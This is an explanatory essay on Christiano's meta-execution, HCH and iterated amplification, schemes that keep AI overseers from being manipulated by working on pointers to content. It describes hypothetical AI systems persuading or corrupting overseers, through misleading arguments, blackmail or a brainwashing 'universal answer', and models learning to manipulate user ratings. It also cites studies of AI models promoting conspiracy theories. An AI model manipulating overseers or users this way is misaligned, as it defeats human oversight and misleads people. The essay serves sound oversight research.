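# Meta-execution: overseers who work on pointers instead of reading the content

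## Why keep an overseer from reading the material?

Meta-execution, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2016, is a scheme for supervising AI systems. It addresses cases in which reading a system's output could mislead the overseer. For example, an AI system might write a long argument that engineers should give it control of a power grid, and a person would have to decide whether the argument is sound. The person would ordinarily read it, but a system that argues better than any human may be able to convince whoever reads its argument, sound or not. A second reader would not help much, since the same text could well fool both.

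Under meta-execution, nobody reads the whole argument. Many copies of the person (in practice, copies of a model that stands in for the person) share the work. A copy may read one small fragment, or only a question that refers to fragments by label, such as "does #3 follow from #1 and #2?", and return a short answer. Other copies combine these answers without opening the text behind the labels. Whoever wrote the argument still controls the text, but the copies now have a large say in what each of them reads. Christiano hoped that this would make the group harder to manipulate than any of its members. But each copy has very little to work with, and he considered it an open question whether such a group could reason well enough to be useful.

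### Amplification, distillation and HCH

The person in the example is an overseer, meaning a person, or a model standing in for one, whose judgments steer or train an AI system. Training needs these judgments when no program can score the result. A program can score a game of Go, for example, but not a plan for a city's transport. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), is about tasks that are also too big for an unaided person to score. The usual fallback is a proxy such as reported user satisfaction, but they warn that a system trained hard on that proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

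Their alternative starts from amplification, which means building a more capable or safer system out of many calls to an existing agent. In their example, an overseer compares two designs for a public transit system by asking which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. Copies of the current model answer these sub-questions, and the overseer combines the answers, which takes value judgments, such as how much risk the city should accept, as well as facts. The sub-questions split further. For example, the cost question leads to one about construction, which leads to a search for comparable projects and an estimate of how this one will differ. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short summary for general readers, gives two conditions for this to work: a person must be able to identify the smaller parts of a piece of the task,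 and must be able to do the smallest pieces directly. The split need not be efficient, because the overseer with helpers does better than one helper alone if the sub-answers help at all.

The combined system is slow because each answer takes many calls, so distillation trains a fast model to reproduce its answers. Christiano and colleagues collected questions with the amplified system's answers and trained the model to produce those answers directly. Iterated amplification alternates between amplification and distillation. At first the model answers at random and the overseer works alone. Then the model learns to answer simple questions, the overseer uses those answers to handle slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those too. Ajeya Cotra, in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), compares this to DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, in which a network suggests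 moves, a search that calls the network many times finds better ones, and the network learns to predict what the search will choose. Unlike Go, which has rules that determine the winner, iterated amplification has no standard for a good answer beyond how the overseer splits questions and combines the replies.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, using a hand-written program as the overseer. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, which split up the questions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples. They pointed out that the tests didn't show whether people can split up real questions. The program looked up single facts and never saw the whole network, because of the network's size.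 Meta-execution imposes a similar restriction on the overseer, but for safety.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is Christiano's ideal of what the process would produce if every step worked perfectly. He described it in January 2016 in *Humans Consulting HCH*. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults further copies, and the result is an idealised tree of people who each answer a question with the help of others working on sub-questions. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, each copy does the same, so the tree never ends and nobody does any work. He can expect to get an answer if he answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated.

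How much could such a tree do? A reader asked Christiano about one with ten levels, where each person has a day to think and can ask ten questions. He put it in the ballpark of getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could use pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. (Such a tree contains more than a billion person-days of work, though no one in it has more than a day to learn anything.)

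The wider idea is called factored cognition, which means solving a hard task through many small contributions from people who each have little context. The term comes from *Factored Cognition*, a project of the non-profit Ought, which starts with a similar thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each. Then every copy gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on. You couldn't answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics alone in that time, and it is far from clear whether you could with a deep enough tree of assistants.

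### How a flaw in the overseer spreads

The overseer's judgment is the only standard in this kind of training, so the model inherits the overseer's weaknesses. Christiano expected any implementation of human judgment to behave surprisingly badly on some inputs, whether because of trickery, threats or a bug in the interface. A model that imitates people competently will also imitate what they do on those inputs. Training a model to win people's approval doesn't avoid the problem, because strong enough training will tend to find cases where people approve of something unwise.

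In this setting, Christiano worries most about a loss of cooperation, which is worse than a wrong answer. He calls an agent corrigible if it is honest, cooperative and willing to be corrected by the people it serves. Other writers had often used the word for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch; *Corrigibility* (2017) broadened it to cover keeping people informed, helping them find mistakes in the system, and leaving them in effective control. He thought an agent could remain corrigible despite small errors, because an agent that is slightly wrong about what people want can still know that they would like its understanding improved, and so help them improve it.

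An attack is an input that makes an overseer leave this cooperative state. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a later explanation of Christiano's approach, gives a misleading philosophical argument and blackmail as examples. Christiano granted that corrigibility a model has merely learned does not adequately protect against such failures.

Working in a group adds another danger, because the copies read one another's answers and a corrupted copy can pass an attack on in its reply. A larger group also gives an attack more chances to corrupt a first copy. Distillation then trains the next model on the group's answers, corrupted or not. A reader of Christiano's HCH post described an extreme case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever receives it into giving the same answer. A tree in which everyone returns that answer would fit the definition of HCH as well as a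 sane one. Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution when chains of questions never end, and that ruling out a bad one would take work.

### Random failures and attacks

Christiano split the misbehaviour of copies into two problems because they need different solutions. Reliability amplification addresses rare, random failures. Suppose each copy goes wrong in one decision out of a hundred, for reasons unrelated to the input. A task that needs ten copies to behave well will then fail almost 10% of the time, so amplification alone makes the group less reliable than its members. His remedy was to have three copies discuss each decision, propose one action each, and vote for the proposals they approve of. Two or more of the three will fail together only about three times in 10,000.

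That figure is a best case. When one copy fails, voting helps only if the other two can recognise good proposals better than chance. Christiano also had to assume that the copies are about equally capable, since a bad copy that was much cleverer than the others could persuade them to agree with it.

Adding more readers doesn't protect against a text that corrupts everyone who reads it, because ten copies of an overseer would all be corrupted. Voting can even make matters worse, since a text that corrupts each reader nine times in ten will corrupt a majority of three readers about 97 times in a hundred. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. A useful measure of security is how hard it is to find an input that makes the group misbehave, since an input that nobody can find does no harm in practice. Christiano thought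 that if each round of amplification multiplied that difficulty, with a distillation step between rounds to limit the computation needed, it might eventually become too hard for any attacker to exploit the human weaknesses.

The method has to work without anyone knowing which inputs are dangerous, because the attacker may be smarter than the people who design the defence. Even if it succeeded completely, it would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human overseer. Training can introduce new weaknesses, which need other remedies.

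Meta-execution, which was Christiano's candidate for security amplification, changes the kind of overseer that iterated amplification relies on. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes a high-bandwidth overseer, who may read as much as time allows, from a low-bandwidth overseer, who sees only inputs from a small finite set. If the set is small enough, people could hope to check it for attacks in advance. Many descriptions of iterated amplification, including the transit example, are easiest to picture with a high-bandwidth overseer, and readers can easily carry the optimism they inspire over to a design in which each overseer sees only a few words at a time.

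### How far AI systems can change people's beliefs

All this assumes that a text can seriously damage its reader's judgment. Recent experiments measure a milder form of that influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a randomly assigned human or AI persuader. Elite competitive debaters, who had about eight hours of paid preparation, moved agreement by 8.3 points relative to a chat about an unrelated topic, and AI systems moved it by a further 4.6. AI systems can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to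 each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model that argued for or against it. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Three of four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while the fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite being told to argue for it.

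These are large effects for one conversation, but they do not show that false arguments can be compelling enough to convince a careful overseer of anything. The figures are averages over online participants who had not been told to expect an attack. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

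The persuasion also doesn't seem to depend on especially compelling wording. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a model that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered conspiracy belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the standard version. Much of the AI's advantage over people appears to come from the volume of text it produces. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

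An overseer still has something to worry about, because participants could hardly tell when they were being misled. In the Hackenburg experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. That is a reason to doubt what an ordinary reader concludes from a long and fluent case. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for the conspiracy theories using only accurate claims, belief still rose by 4 to 5 points, apparently because the model picked out suggestive facts and left out the context. This could be a problem for meta-execution itself, since copies that checked such an argument one fragment at a time might find nothing wrong with any of it.

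## How can someone work on data they hold only as pointers?

A copy needs a way to refer to text it has not read if it is to say whether #3 follows from #1 and #2. Christiano borrowed the pointer from programming for this purpose. A pointer is a label, such as #1, that refers to a piece of data without showing it, and opening the pointer reveals the data. A message is a short text that may contain pointers to other messages. For example, someone who receives the message "What is #1 × #2?" knows that there are two numbers to multiply but not what they are.

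Messages can represent large objects because they can contain pointers to other messages. Christiano took this idea from his earlier scheme, annotated functional programming, which builds data from natural-language templates with slots, such as "the list with first element __ and remaining elements __". The first slot might hold a pointer to an essay, while the second holds a pointer to another message built on the same template, and so on down to a message that reads "the empty list". A list of a million essays is then a chain of messages, none of which needs to be longer than a line or so, and a pointer to the first gives access to all of them. An essay can likewise be a first sentence followed by a pointer to the rest, and a sentence can be split into words and letters.

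Pointers are useful even if nobody is trying to manipulate anyone. Ought (2018) gives the example of asking why the protagonist of a book crashed the car. Helpers who communicate only in plain text can't pass that question on, because it would have to include the whole book. A request for an inspiring essay about architecture has the opposite problem, because the answer is too long to send back. Ought wanted pointers mainly to get around these size limits, while meta-execution also uses them to limit what each person reads.

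### What a worker can do

A worker is one copy doing one piece of the job. A workspace is everything that worker sees at one moment: the question, any notes, the sub-questions asked so far with their answers, and some pointers. At the start it contains only the question. The worker can then perform four operations.

The first way is to open a pointer, which adds the text behind it to the workspace. That text usually contains more pointers, which stay closed. For example, opening a pointer to a list of essays shows one line containing two new pointers, but none of the essays.

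A worker can also ask a sub-question that contains pointers the worker has never opened. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker who receives "What is #1 × #2?" can ask someone else "Is #1 equal to 1?" If the answer is yes, the worker can reply with #2 without having looked at either number.

Workers can also package data when they ask sub-questions. When a worker puts part of a question in brackets, that part becomes a new message, which the recipient sees as a single closed pointer. Suppose a worker asks for the smallest item in [the list with first element #1 and remaining elements #2]. The recipient sees only a request for the smallest item in #1, where #1 now points to the whole bracketed message, and has to open it to find out that it is a list with a first element and a remainder. The asker chooses what to put behind a pointer, but the recipient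 can still open it. Since pointers don't stop a worker from opening all of them, reading has to be limited some other way, and Ought wanted to cap the visible part of each workspace at a fixed size.

The third operation is to create a new agent, which the worker can question more than once. The last is to reply, which ends the worker's job and sends a message back to whoever asked. A reply can contain unopened pointers too, so a worker can return an object it has never seen.

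### Counting a list without reading it

Ought shows how these operations combine, using the example of finding the length of a list. Suppose #1 refers to a list of three long essays. The first worker sees "What is the length of list #1?" and asks another worker "Is #1 empty?" The answer is no, so the first worker asks "What is the remainder of list #1?" and gets back #2, a pointer to the same list without its first essay. The first worker then asks for the length of #2 and gets back a closed pointer, #3. Finally, the worker asks "What is 1 + #3?", receives #4, and returns it.

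The worker who has to find the length of the shorter list does the same. Pointer numbering restarts in each workspace, so this worker also sees a question about "list #1". The list shrinks by one essay each time until a worker gets the empty list and replies 0. Each earlier worker then returns a length one greater than the one they received.

Fourteen workers take part. The table numbers them in the order they start and groups those who saw the same thing.

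| Workers | Question | What else they saw | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 | What is the length of list #1? | The answer "No", and the closed pointers #2, #3 and #4 | #4 |
| 2, 5, 8 | Is #1 empty? | Behind #1: "the list with first element #2 and remaining elements #3" | No |
| 3, 6, 9 | What is the remainder of list #1? | Behind #1: the same line | #3 |
| 10 | What is the length of list #1? | The answer "Yes" | 0 |
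| 11 | Is #1 empty? | Behind #1: "the empty list" | Yes |
| 12 | What is 1 + #1? | Behind #1: 0 | 1 |
| 13 | What is 1 + #1? | Behind #1: 1 | 2 |
| 14 | What is 1 + #1? | Behind #1: 2 | 3 |

Whoever asked the original question opens the reply and finds the answer, 3, although nobody opened an essay. Worker 1 was responsible for the whole question but never learned the answer, and couldn't have distinguished this list from one with a million items. Workers 1, 4 and 7 had identical workspaces even though their lists had different lengths, so software can record one worker's actions and reuse them.

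Workers can do many jobs this way. Ought describes workers who apply an operation to every item in a list, where the operation is itself a message behind a pointer, #2. The worker in charge takes the first item, asks someone to apply #2 to it, and passes on the rest of the list, without knowing what the operation is or what the list contains.

### When someone has to read

Counting is an unusually favourable case because the answer doesn't depend on what the essays are about. Ought's taxonomy also has a worker summarise a book, and here the worker has to open pointers to get anywhere. The first one reveals the sentence "Who is John Galt?", which opens Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, and a pointer to the next sentence. The worker opens that, then the one after it. (The labels are not essential. An e-book that shows one page at a time, with arrows to turn it, works in much the same way.)

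A worker with fifteen minutes can't get far into a long novel, but the job can be split among many workers. One summarises the opening pages, others summarise the rest, and another combines the results. Some worker still has to read each sentence that matters to the summary, and whoever combines two summaries has to read both. Pointers only spare any single worker from having to read the whole book. They don't guarantee that people who have each seen a page or two can together produce a good summary.

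Checking an argument is more like the book example than the list example, because whether #3 follows from #1 and #2 depends on what they say. Workers eventually have to look at some of the content, but they have some choice about how much. A worker could first ask what form the argument takes, and learn that #1 is a general rule and #2 a particular case, before anyone reads the details of either.

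### Agents that remember a conversation

So far each sub-question has gone to a new worker who knows nothing of earlier ones. This makes follow-up questions awkward, so Christiano also allowed pointers to agents, which Ought writes with an @ sign to set them apart from other pointers. Suppose a worker creates an agent, @1, that has not yet seen any messages, and asks it for the size of an American football field. Along with the answer, the worker gets a new pointer, @2, to the same agent after the exchange. The worker can then ask @2 "What about a soccer field?" and get a sensible reply, because @2 has seen the earlier question. The follow-up would make no sense to @1, which still refers to the agent before the exchange.

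Messages can contain pointers to agents as well as to data. For example, one worker could send a second worker pointers to two agents, and ask the second worker to have the agents debate #1 and to return a list of their arguments.

HCH with these additions is called strong HCH. The plain version, in which people exchange only ordinary text and each question gets one answer, is called weak HCH. Christiano came to use "HCH" for the strong version, but many readers take it to mean the weak one. He described meta-execution as annotated functional programming plus strong HCH plus one more layer of indirection, which hides the question itself.

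@1 still exists after the exchange, so the worker can go back to it and ask something else, and that second conversation will contain no trace of football. Christiano could assume this because his agents are software, which a computer can save and copy at any point. Nobody can return a person to the state they were in before a conversation, so Ought's workaround for experiments with people was to treat the workspace as the agent. Different people answer different messages to the same pointer, and each reads the record of what came before, which leaves out anything the earlier person had in mind but didn't write down.

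### Why nothing changes once it exists

As with agents, workers can make new messages but can't alter old ones. If a worker asks someone to sort the list #1, the reply will be a pointer to a new, sorted list, and #1 will still refer to the unsorted list for the rest of the computation. New objects can share parts with old ones, which reduces copying. For instance, the worker who returned the remainder of the list of essays copied nothing and only passed on an existing pointer.

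Programmers call a system of this kind purely functional and its data immutable. The programming language Lisp is closely related. Most everyday software instead constantly overwrites its own memory. Christiano chose the less common approach because a program that overwrites memory depends on conventions about which parts of it may change, when, and who is relying on them. Every such program has different conventions, and a worker who sees one small workspace can't discover them. The people who set up the system would have to teach them to the agent at the beginning, before anyone knew what programs it would run.

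Suppose a worker counting the names on a list notices a duplicate and deletes it. That helps if the list is for sending invitations. But if the list records who paid a bill each month, the worker has destroyed evidence of a payment, and another worker who was halfway through adding up the payments will get the wrong total. The first worker couldn't tell from a few lines which kind of list it was.

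With immutable data the problem doesn't arise, because a worker's only effect is the reply. The worker only needs to understand what an accurate and helpful answer to the question would be, and no one has to know how other workers will later use an object. Ought similarly told workers to return whatever is most helpful to the agent who created them. Ought thought that if changes could affect distant parts of the computation without passing through that agent, it would be less clear what a well-meaning worker should do.

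Christiano's case for this design was partly a matter of taste. He acknowledged that many other models of computation look just as good at first sight, but said he would be curious to hear of one as natural. Ought explored several alternatives that allow changes. In one, every workspace starts with an answer such as "I don't know" and stays open after that first reply. Workers keep returning to make small improvements, and the system flags any workspace that relied on the old answer as out of date. This makes mistakes easier to repair than in the purely functional version, where a worker's reply is final and a bad reply near the top of the tree spoils the result unless the person who receives it notices. However, the editable version needs an algorithm to decide which workspace needs attention next, since no worker sees more than one.

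Immutable data is also poorly suited to interacting with the outside world. Once a worker messages a customer, nobody can go back to the customer as they were before. For such cases, Ought suggested pointers that workers can't copy. Sending a message to &1 uses up that pointer and produces a new one, &2, so two workers can never hold separate, conflicting conversations with the same customer.

### Budgets

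Christiano also described a version with a budget, which keeps the tree of questions from growing forever. The first worker gets a fixed number of operations, such as a billion, and opening a pointer or sending a message uses one. A worker who sends a message must also give the recipient part of the remaining budget. The recipient returns whatever is left with the reply. A worker whose budget reaches zero has to reply at once, but can reply with an error message to ask for more and explain why.

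By this rule, counting the three essays takes 23 operations, 13 for the sub-questions and 10 for the pointers that workers opened. Each further item on the list adds seven operations, so a billion operations would be enough for a list of over 140 million items.

The first worker doesn't know how long the list is, and so can't tell how much of the budget to pass on with the question about the rest of the list. The worker can simply keep two operations for the final addition and pass on everything else, because anything unused will come back. Dividing the budget is harder when several sub-questions compete for it and the worker has to guess which deserves the most effort.

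A budget also makes it possible to say what the system should achieve. Ought hoped for a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable level of quality, some finite amount of work would be enough to reach that quality, since nobody can build an infinite tree.

### Any program, in principle

With these few operations, workers can in one sense do everything that a computer can. Sub-questions and pointers together make the system computationally universal, meaning that it can run any program, given enough time and memory.

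One argument uses the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any program. It has a long tape of symbols and a fixed table of rules. At each step it reads one symbol and uses the table to determine what to write in its place, which way to move and which rule to apply next. Ought proposes to give each step to a different worker and to store the tape as a linked list that runs in both directions. Each worker sees the current symbol, a pointer to what lies on either side, and the rules, so the job stays the same size however long the tape is.

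The textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* contains an evaluator, a short program that runs other programs written in Scheme, a version of Lisp. Ought also expected workers to be able to carry out the evaluator's instructions by hand without much trouble, because messages are very similar to Scheme's data. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes how an Ought engineer later did something comparable with the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language.

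Pointers extend what these systems can be proved to solve. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger compared idealised versions of weak and strong HCH by asking which yes-or-no problems each could solve. He assumed that the trained model answers perfectly and modelled every person as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its work doesn't explode as questions get longer. He proved that strong HCH, which uses pointers, can solve any problem that some program is certain to solve eventually. For weak HCH, which uses plain text, his first proof covered only problems that a program can solve in a moderate amount of memory. He later proved in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* that it can solve any problem that takes a program up to exponential time.

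The second proof gets around the lack of pointers by having workers ask about one cell of the tape at a time. Workers who communicate in plain text can't hand over a very long tape, but they can ask what symbol was in cell 40,000 after a million steps. The answer depends on the answers to a few similar questions about the step before. The numbers in these questions are short enough to write down even for an enormous number of steps, but they become too long if the computation is long enough. Workers with pointers never meet this limit, since they pass on only a symbol and a few labels.

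No real group of people or models comes close to meeting Hubinger's assumptions. His workers also solve every problem by imitating a Turing machine, which would be far too slow for a task like planning a city's transport. If each step took a person one minute, a billion steps would take about 1,900 years of work, while an ordinary computer does that many in about a second. Such a system would be practical only if trained models took over nearly all of the steps.

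A more basic reason not to read too much into universality is that a universal machine, such as a laptop, doesn't help someone who has no program for the task. Everyone knows how to count a list, but nobody has written down a procedure for judging whether an essay's argument is sound, and even workers who follow rules perfectly need someone to supply the rules. Ought drew the same distinction in its talk. If a group working this way fails at a problem, it must be because the workers couldn't come up with the right program through a series of short tasks, since the system is able to run it.

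Ought suggested making the search for a method part of the job. The first worker asks "What approach should we take to problem #1?", gets back a pointer, #2, to a plan, and then asks what happens when someone applies #2 to #1. With a larger budget for the first question, the workers can look for a better plan, and they can use some of that budget to work out how to search for plans. But the planners work under the same restrictions as everyone else, so they have to devise a method for a hard problem in pieces of about fifteen minutes each.

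## What does meta-execution add to pointers?

In the list example, the first worker could read the question "What is the length of list #1?" because its writer hid only the list. With pointers alone, whoever writes the question decides what to hide. If the writer is an attacker, they can show the first worker a harmful sentence by leaving it unhidden.

Meta-execution takes this choice away from the writer. Before any worker sees anything, a simple program puts the entire input behind a pointer, and does the same with the agent's state, which is what the agent remembers from earlier inputs. Whether the input is a greeting or a long argument, the first worker always gets the same question: "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?"

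In meta-execution, the workers decide how an agent that had received the user's question should respond, rather than answering it directly. Christiano called this a level of indirection. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, he hoped that a group might answer a question this way without any member having to consider anything as complex as the question itself.

### The formula Meta(HCH(A))

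Christiano writes the scheme as Meta(HCH(A)), where A is an agent and HCH and Meta each turn one agent into another. In *alba*, his code for a proposed way of training AI systems, he defines an agent as anything that takes an observation and returns an action and a new version of itself.

A is the starting agent, which may be a person at a keyboard, and it reads and types ordinary text. HCH(A) is a group of workers, all copies of A, who use pointers as described above. Each worker still reads and types text, because the software displays the workspace as text and accepts typed commands such as "view #3". But the group as a whole receives one message and returns another. Meta connects such a group to the outside world by turning incoming text into a message, giving the group the standard question about it, and turning the group's reply back into text.

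Meta(HCH(A)) therefore has the same kinds of input and output as A, so it can replace A anywhere, including inside another group. This lets the process repeat. In a second round, each worker is itself a Meta(HCH(A)), so a group of copies of A chooses every command that the worker types.

Ought describes meta-execution with this second layer already in place. If M(H) is any mechanism that calls on a person, H, at each step, then Ought's version is M(M(H)), which in Christiano's notation would be HCH(Meta(HCH(H))). Suppose an outer worker has to find out why the protagonist of a book crashed the car. Normally a person would look at the workspace and choose a sub-question. Instead, the whole workspace goes behind a pointer, and an inner group is asked "What action should we take in context #1?" The group's answer becomes the outer worker's next action. People still make all the decisions, but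 they now decide how to choose an action, which affects the original task only indirectly.

### A five-word request

Suppose a user types "Please add two and three". The program first turns the text into a tree of messages. In Ought's example of such a tree, a question consists of a first word and the remaining words, and the first word consists of a first letter, R, and the remaining letters, which begin with e. The user's five-word request becomes 51 messages: six for the list of words (including one that marks its end), 25 for the lists of letters, and 20 for the letters themselves.

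The table gives a hypothetical example of how workers could handle the request. Pointers and brackets work as before.

| Worker | Question | What else the worker saw | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2? | Behind #1: "an agent that has received no input"; the closed pointers #3 and #4 | Write #4, then be in state [an agent that was in state #1, received #2 and wrote #4] |
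| 2 | What does request #1 ask for? | Pointers to five closed words, and the replies of workers 3 to 7 | [carry out #12 on #13 and #14] |
| 3 | What kind of word is #1? | P, l, e, a, s, e | A polite word |
| 4 | What kind of word is #1? | a, d, d | An instruction, [addition] |
| 5 | What kind of word is #1? | t, w, o | A number, [2] |
| 6 | What kind of word is #1? | a, n, d | A joining word |
| 7 | What kind of word is #1? | t, h, r, e, e | A number, [3] |
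| 8 | What is the result of doing #1? | Behind #1: "carry out #2 on #3 and #4"; behind #2: "addition"; the closed pointer #5 | #5 |
| 9 | What is #1 + #2? | Behind #1: 2; behind #2: 3 | [5] |
| 10 | What text should an agent write if it does #1? | Worker 1's reply, with its pointers closed | A pointer to the text |
| 11 to 34 | Short questions that spell out the text, such as "Is text #1 empty?" | The text "5", the empty text, or a number no larger than 53 | A one-word answer or a pointer |
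| 35 | What state should an agent be in after it does #1? | Worker 1's reply, with its pointers closed | A pointer to the new state |

Worker 1 asked what the request was for, got back #3, asked for the result of doing #3, and got back #4. A careful worker would also have asked whether the agent should do #3. Worker 2 worked out the grammar without learning that the request was about addition or which numbers it contained. Nobody read the whole sentence. Worker 9 saw nearly everything that mattered, because somebody had to add the numbers, but saw it as a short sum written by other workers, with none of the user's own wording.

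One call is a copy of A looking at its workspace and opening a pointer, asking a question or replying. Workers 1 to 9 need 73 calls to decide what to do, including 50 for reading letters and identifying words. Turning the decision into text and a new state takes another 52, for a total of 125 calls to answer "5".

### Turning the reply back into text

The last 26 workers are needed because a program can't parse the group's reply, which workers may phrase however they like. One might return "the sum of #1 and #2", and another "the text with first character #1 and nothing after it". The program has to get the same definite text from either description, so it asks questions until the answers are simple enough for it to recognise.

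Christiano's program starts by asking "What string should the agent output?", where a string is a piece of text. The answer is a message, so the program asks for the first character and then for the rest of the string. For each character, it asks for the ASCII code, a standard number that represents the character on a computer. The code also comes back as a message, so the program asks whether the number is zero and then whether it is even or odd. The whole string can be reduced to yes-or-no questions this way. If the answer to one of them is anything other than "yes" or "no", the program asks again.

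The character "5" has the code 53. To recover that number, the program can check whether it is odd, get half of it (rounded down), and repeat this with 26, 13, 6, 3 and 1 until it reaches zero. With odd as 1 and even as 0, the answers are the binary digits of 53 (110101) from right to left. This takes 19 questions. Five more get the character and its code and check that no more text follows. These 24 questions account for workers 11 to 34.

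This method takes 26 questions for each lowercase letter, so a reply of 1,000 letters takes about 26,000. Nearly all of the questions are trivial, and a small table of stored answers could replace most of the workers. But the program has to do very little, and it never has to interpret a sentence.

Updating the state is much simpler. Once the program has the text, it sends the question of what state the agent should end up in, and stores the returned message unchanged. The program doesn't need to spell out the state, because only workers have to understand it.

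### Sentences with less obvious grammar

Worker 2's job was easy because the request followed a simple pattern. When a reader asked Christiano to show how workers would find the meaning of a harder sentence, he suggested trying every way of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, a worker asks for the most plausible meanings of the two halves, then asks which meanings those could combine to produce and how plausible each result is. Other workers handle each half the same way.

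If they go down to single words, each extra word triples the number of phrases to interpret. A five-word sentence leads to 81 questions. The reader's sentence, about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still, had 20 words and would lead to about 1.2 billion. Christiano acknowledged that working through the whole tree is exponentially slow. But most of the questions are repeats, because a 20-word sentence contains only 210 different unbroken phrases. Storing the meaning of each phrase would avoid nearly all of that work.

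Storing answers doesn't guarantee the workers will find the right meaning. The reader picked this sentence because it was subtly ambiguous, and Christiano wasn't sure the workers could find the second meaning without searching a very large database for similar uses or deliberately considering nearby meanings. A fluent reader may notice both meanings at once without being able to explain how.

Software can also reuse decisions across requests, as it could with the identical workspaces in the list example. If the request were "Please multiply six and seven", Workers 1 and 2 would do exactly the same things, so only workers who saw something different would have to make new decisions.

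### Carrying on a conversation

After the group answers "5", the user might type "Now double the answer". The first worker gets the standard question again, but #1 now refers to the new state, which reads "an agent that was in state #1, received #2 and wrote #3". A worker who needs to know what "the answer" is can follow #3 to find the 5. The top line of the state stays the same length even after a hundred exchanges, because its first pointer refers to the earlier history.

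Ought suggests putting a transcript behind a pointer instead. The program gives the group a pointer, #1, to the conversation so far, along with the question of how to reply. It sends the group's answer to the user, adds the user's reply to the transcript, and reruns the whole computation. The question stays the same, but workers who open the transcript see the user's new reply and may act differently.

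In both versions, only the program communicates with the user, and nothing reaches the user until the computation has finished. Workers can therefore draft several replies and discard most of them. The single-use pointers described earlier instead let one worker hold the connection to a customer, which means making sure that nobody else uses it.

Rerunning everything for each message would be wasteful if most of the transcript hadn't changed. Ought therefore records which parts of the computation looked at the transcript and flags only those that depend on something new, as in its editable workspaces. The old answers can be reused for the rest. The transcript records only what the user and the system said to each other, so any plans the workers made along the way would be lost. To preserve these plans, Ought adds a pointer to a state alongside the pointer to the transcript, and asks the group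 for both a message and a new state. This is almost the same as Christiano's question, with the full transcript in place of the latest input.

### What would be missing without the indirection

Workers can do a lot with pointers alone, so it isn't obvious that meta-execution needs the extra step of indirection. Liam Donovan, a reader who found this part especially confusing, asked on the forum LessWrong what the scheme would look like without it. His best guess was that the tree of workers would start from the specific question someone wants answered, instead of the generic "what should the agent do next". He also asked whether the pointers and the tree mainly make the system more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure.

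His guess about the starting question fits how both Christiano and Ought describe the scheme. In the example above, a tree without the indirection would begin with a worker who reads "Please add two and three" and asks for the sum. That takes far less work, and for a harmless request it is better in every way. But if the request contained a sentence that corrupts its readers, the first worker would read it and then direct everything that follows.

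Someone could hide the question manually by typing "Answer #1" and putting the rest behind the pointer. This protects the first worker from the original text, but not from an attack that a corrupted worker passes on in a reply. The first round of meta-execution has the same weakness. A second round reduces it because the program treats each worker's entire workspace, including replies from others, as an input, and an inner group examines that input piece by piece.

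Donovan's division between capability and security is also roughly right. Workers with pointers can already run any program in principle, so the indirection can't expand the set of problems they could solve with unlimited time. But Christiano proposed meta-execution for both purposes, and another reader saw a use for it even when nobody fears an attack. An overseer who has time for only one chapter of a maths textbook can't learn the concepts needed for a problem at the end of the book. A group might still work with those concepts as objects behind pointers, even if no member could reason about them directly. Ordinary pointers would allow much of this too, so it is a weaker reason than security to add the extra layer.

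Meta-execution can take a lot of computation. Counting the three essays took 37 actions, including the 14 replies. If choosing each action took 125 calls, as many as the five-word request took, the count would take 4,625 calls. Adding another layer would raise that to more than half a million. Distillation after each round is supposed to prevent this growth.

### Planning beforehand and checking afterwards

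Ought contrasts meta-execution with reflection, in which workers examine a computation that has already taken place. A worker gives the command "reflect" and receives a pointer to the whole tree of workspaces. Others can then answer questions about the tree, such as how much of the budget went on each kind of operation, or whether any part of the computation searched through more than a million possibilities. (Christiano's code has a command with the same name, but it only returns a pointer to the agent that used it.)

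Reflection is meant for failures that nobody can see from a single workspace, because each worker may act sensibly on what is in front of them while the group as a whole goes wrong. If the record also covers the workspaces above the one where the worker gave the command, it can save some communication. For example, a worker who doesn't know whether to give an area in square metres can have someone look up what the answer is for, instead of asking whoever posed the question.

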